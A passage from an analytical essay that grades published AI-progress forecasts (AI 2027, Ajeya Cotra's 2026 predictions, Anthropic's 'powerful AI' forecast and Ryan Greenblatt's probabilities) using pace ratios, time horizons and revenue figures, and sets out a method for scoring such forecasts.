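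The scenario's later numbers have had mixed results so far. Its leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reported that Anthropic had passed the revenue figure by the end of July. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking investment in September at a little over half the scenario's valuation.

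Many predictions in *AI 2027* have no numbers. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of these to be on schedule, including the arrival of impressive but unreliable AI agents. They marked a passage about training AI to follow a written specification as correct but easy, because it was already true when they wrote it. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimated the real lead at zero to two months. The scenario also has China's government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing acquiring compute in mid-2026. This was a larger miss, as the group had seen no sign of either by August.

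### From pace to dates

Kokotajlo uses the pace ratio as another way to forecast arrival dates. If the scenario's equivalent of the Automated Coder comes in about January 2027, that is 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's speed, it takes

21 / 0.75 = 28 months

which runs from April 2025 to August 2027. At 60%, it takes 35 months and arrives in March 2028. These results match the dates the AI Futures Project gives, mid-2027 and early 2028. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight, and moved his own median for the Automated Coder only one month earlier because of it.

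In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, the same calculation with a ratio of 0.65 put this transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The division assumes that the ratio stays the same while progress accelerates. This is exactly right if the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, and the real speed is 75% of the scenario's at every level of capability. Every part of the scenario, including the fastest, then takes a third longer.

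The assumption fails if AI helps with research less than it does in the scenario. In the table, the part of the progress multiplier above 1 is always half as large as in the scenario, and everything else is the same.

| Multiplier in the scenario | Real multiplier | Pace ratio for software |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 13 | 0.52 |

Progress in this world is at first nearly as fast as in the scenario, but about half as fast by the time AI does most of the research. A grader who projected the early ratio of 0.92 forward would expect superintelligence much too soon. The low grade for uplift makes this a serious possibility.

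A constant ratio can also give a date that is too late. At a ratio of 0.75, AI would be four months behind the scenario after 16 months. If AI started four months behind and has kept pace since, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2027 instead of August.

The time-horizon prediction will soon test the assumption. In the model run that gave a ratio of 1.04, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's best figure in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes. To reach 120 hours, the horizon would have to double 5.3 times by the end of December, about once every six and a half weeks. The predicted curve becomes so steep that a measure that was on schedule in February could be far behind by December without slowing down.

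### Grading one's own forecast

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which helps because they know what they meant by each one. They published a spreadsheet of the individual grades and reported results that made them look worse, including the 0.66 and the miss on China. But they also wrote the predictions, chose the categories and decided which items had expired. For uplift, they compared one of their own guesses with another.

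Anyone can check the benchmark and revenue figures, but an outside opinion is useful for the rest. In late 2025, Greenblatt thought AI was roughly four months behind *AI 2027*. If AI was level with the scenario when the scenario came out almost seven months earlier, it had since moved at only about 0.4 times the scenario's pace. At 0.65 times that pace, it would have been a little over two months behind. Greenblatt has since written a policy plan with the scenario's authors, so he isn't a complete outsider either.

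Prediction markets can show which claims other people considered bold. In March 2026, on the play-money market Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, traders gave a 70% chance to the scenario's annual revenue figure for its leading company and 9% to China nationalizing AI research. They gave 28% to the claim that a company would release a model trained with 10^27 operations by the end of 2025. That date had passed, but the outcome was still unclear because companies rarely publish their training compute. The scenario's good grades for compute therefore depend partly on estimates.

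### Cotra's predictions

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors* and now works at METR, answered the AI Digest survey for 2025 in December 2024. In January 2026 she reviewed her answers and published predictions for the new year. Her predicted scores for the end of 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, on which OpenAI announced o3's results about a week after she answered. She predicted that the three leading companies' combined annualized revenue would reach about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), notes that these errors are the opposite of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. She still came third in the survey, which shows that the other respondents made large errors too.

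Her medians for the end of 2026 cover some of the same quantities.

| Quantity | At the time of the forecast | Median | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | At least 16 hours (May) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | – | 167 (September) |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | More than $105 billion without xAI (August) |

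The latest revenue figure adds Anthropic's $65 billion to the $40 billion for OpenAI that The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). In late September, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) cited unnamed sources for a much higher OpenAI figure. If Axios's figure is right, the combined total has already passed $130 billion.

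Cotra's revenue forecast is inconsistent. She gave a median of $110 billion and described it as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion baseline. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion, which now looks closer to the likely result. The $110 billion figure is the one to grade, since she labelled it as her median and readers could check it.

Her ECI forecast is close but shows little skill. The index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so anyone who extended the trend would have predicted 169 or 170. By September the index had risen 13 of the 15 points she expected for the whole year.

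The time-horizon forecast failed quickly. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. The horizon had to double only once more in the remaining ten months to reach her median forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. But her original forecast had given about a 20% chance that the horizon would become too long for METR to measure accurately. METR now considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so that will be the outcome unless it finishes new tasks by December.

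She also listed five tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of the year, such as organizing a child's birthday party, and five that it probably wouldn't, such as organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She gave each of the ten predictions about an 80% chance of being right. Grading them takes judgement, and her prediction about mathematics papers has already proved hard to resolve.

The forecast closest to the progress multiplier was Cotra's 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She would count the research as fully automated if dismissing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow progress by less than 25%. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again. If it doesn't happen, her log score for this claim will be −0.11, compared with −0.01 for someone who said 1%, so a single year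 can hardly distinguish the two forecasters.

### Anthropic's forecast

In March 2025, in a blog post on its recommendations for the US government's AI plan, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows that the document Anthropic submitted was less definite, saying only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" that period. The blog post also cited an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which had allowed that it could take much longer. A grader who reads these statements as a 50% forecast will give Anthropic a different score for the same outcome than one who reads them as 25%.

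Greenblatt assumed a 50% probability and took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do essentially all AI research without people, as well as most remote scientific and office work. He would count the forecast as failed if AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until then, so he worked out what would have to happen first. In *AI 2027*, AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He thought real progress in October 2025 was about where the scenario had been in June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so every stage had to take about 60% as long as in the scenario. Anthropic's forecast therefore required a pace ratio of about 1.6 from October 2025 on, though the ratio had been below 1 until then. The table gives his checkpoints.

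| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | – |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

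Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower than this. He thought December 2026 would look like the March 2026 row, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast. Because the two forecasts diverged so soon, the results for 2026 could be evidence for or against each.

So far, events have fallen between the two forecasts. In spring 2026 Greenblatt estimated, with low confidence, that research engineering at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.75. That nearly met the March checkpoint and was about eight months ahead of his own forecast. The time-horizon trend he had relied on projected 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached both by May.

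Anthropic's forecast looks worse at the later checkpoints. Sources differ on whether engineers were working almost three times as fast by June. Anthropic's staff survey put the multiple at 4 in April, while Kokotajlo estimated 2 for coding in August. The September row requires that AI usually complete months of engineering work, which nobody outside the companies can check directly. But on Anthropic's own index, AI led only 26% of the company's research work in August. The forecast runs until mid-2027, but progress would now have to be much faster than in the first nine months of 2026 for it to come true.

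Greenblatt worked backwards from Anthropic's forecast using the shape of the timeline in *AI 2027*, but Anthropic never endorsed that shape. If Anthropic expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027, missing the September checkpoint would not count against its forecast. Greenblatt said he was assuming fairly smooth progress and invited correction.

### Greenblatt's own probabilities

Greenblatt has estimated several times the probability that AI will be able to do all AI research by one particular date. This makes his changes of mind easier to follow than a series of medians would.

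| Forecast made | Chance by the start of 2029 | Chance by the start of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 50% |
| August 2025 | 15% | 45% |
| April 2026 | About 26% | – |

Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) explains the first change. He had thought much larger training runs might produce a sudden jump in 2025, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August, but they had not. He then expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. It doubled roughly every three and a half months over 2025 as a whole, and jumped again in early 2026.

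He reversed his position in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months or years, where it could easily test its own work and keep fixing mistakes. He reported that he had expected AI's time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was around 20 times as long.

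His probability fell by 10 points and then rose by about 11. He describes his guesses as unstable, and they had moved towards later dates in the week before he published. Two revisions are too few to tell whether he overreacts, but they do show that his August 2025 forecast gave too much weight to a few disappointing months. The median date for a slightly easier milestone was early 2031. At that milestone, a company would do better to dismiss its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020.

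Greenblatt has also said in advance how certain evidence would change his forecasts. If AI really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years away, according to Redwood Research. If AI met the June 2026 checkpoint, he expected to assign a 20% chance to full automation of AI research by early 2027. A grader can later check whether he revised his forecasts as he said he would.

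### How to judge a record

A grader should finalize the list of predictions before looking up any outcomes. The list should contain every dated claim, including those that have expired or now look foolish. Two people can draw it up separately to see where they disagree. They should mark claims that were already true when published and group claims that depend on the same event.

Next, the grader has to recover the forecaster's distributions. Cotra's revenue percentiles are enough to fit one, but it has to be lopsided on a log scale, where her 80th percentile is much further from the median than her 20th. For *What 2026 Looks Like*, the grader can only try several probabilities for every claim, such as 60% and 90%, and see whether the verdict changes. The story in *AI 2027* runs earlier than its authors' published medians, so the grader should score the two separately.

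A grader also has to settle which conditions a forecast assumes before checking its outcome. Greenblatt thinks his forecasts mostly exclude aggressive government action against AI but include ordinary regulation, and he isn't sure this is the right choice. The grader has to decide whether the training pauses of 2026 matter for such a forecast before knowing which decision would help Greenblatt.

A grader then needs to compare the forecast with at least two baselines: a continuation of the existing trend and, if possible, what well-informed people expected at the time. The trend baseline would show that Cotra's ECI forecast added almost nothing, while knowing what informed people expected in 2021 would show how much of Kokotajlo's story that year was new to them.

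A grader can score forecasts given as distributions with the log score and the CRPS, and forecasts given only as medians with the absolute error on the log scale. The average pace ratio is not a substitute, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If one quantity moved at half its predicted speed and another at 1.5 times its predicted speed, the ratios average 1.0, which looks perfect. Averaging the size of each error avoids this.

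Finally, the grader should publish the results under each reasonable choice. The table lists them for *AI 2027*, along with the Automated Coder date that the 21-month calculation gives for each pace ratio.

| Way of grading | Pace ratio | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| February, averaged by category | 0.58 to 0.66 | December 2027 to April 2028 |
| February, averaged by single prediction | 0.75 to 0.84 | May to August 2027 |
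| August, without the old items | 0.70 to 0.90 | March to October 2027 |
| Time horizon only, against the published graph | 0.66 | December 2027 |
| Time horizon only, against the model run | 1.04 | December 2026 |

The choice of average in February moves the date by up to eleven months, and the choice of curve for the time horizon moves it by a year. All of these dates assume a constant ratio, and the time-horizon figures for the end of 2026 will be an early test of that assumption.
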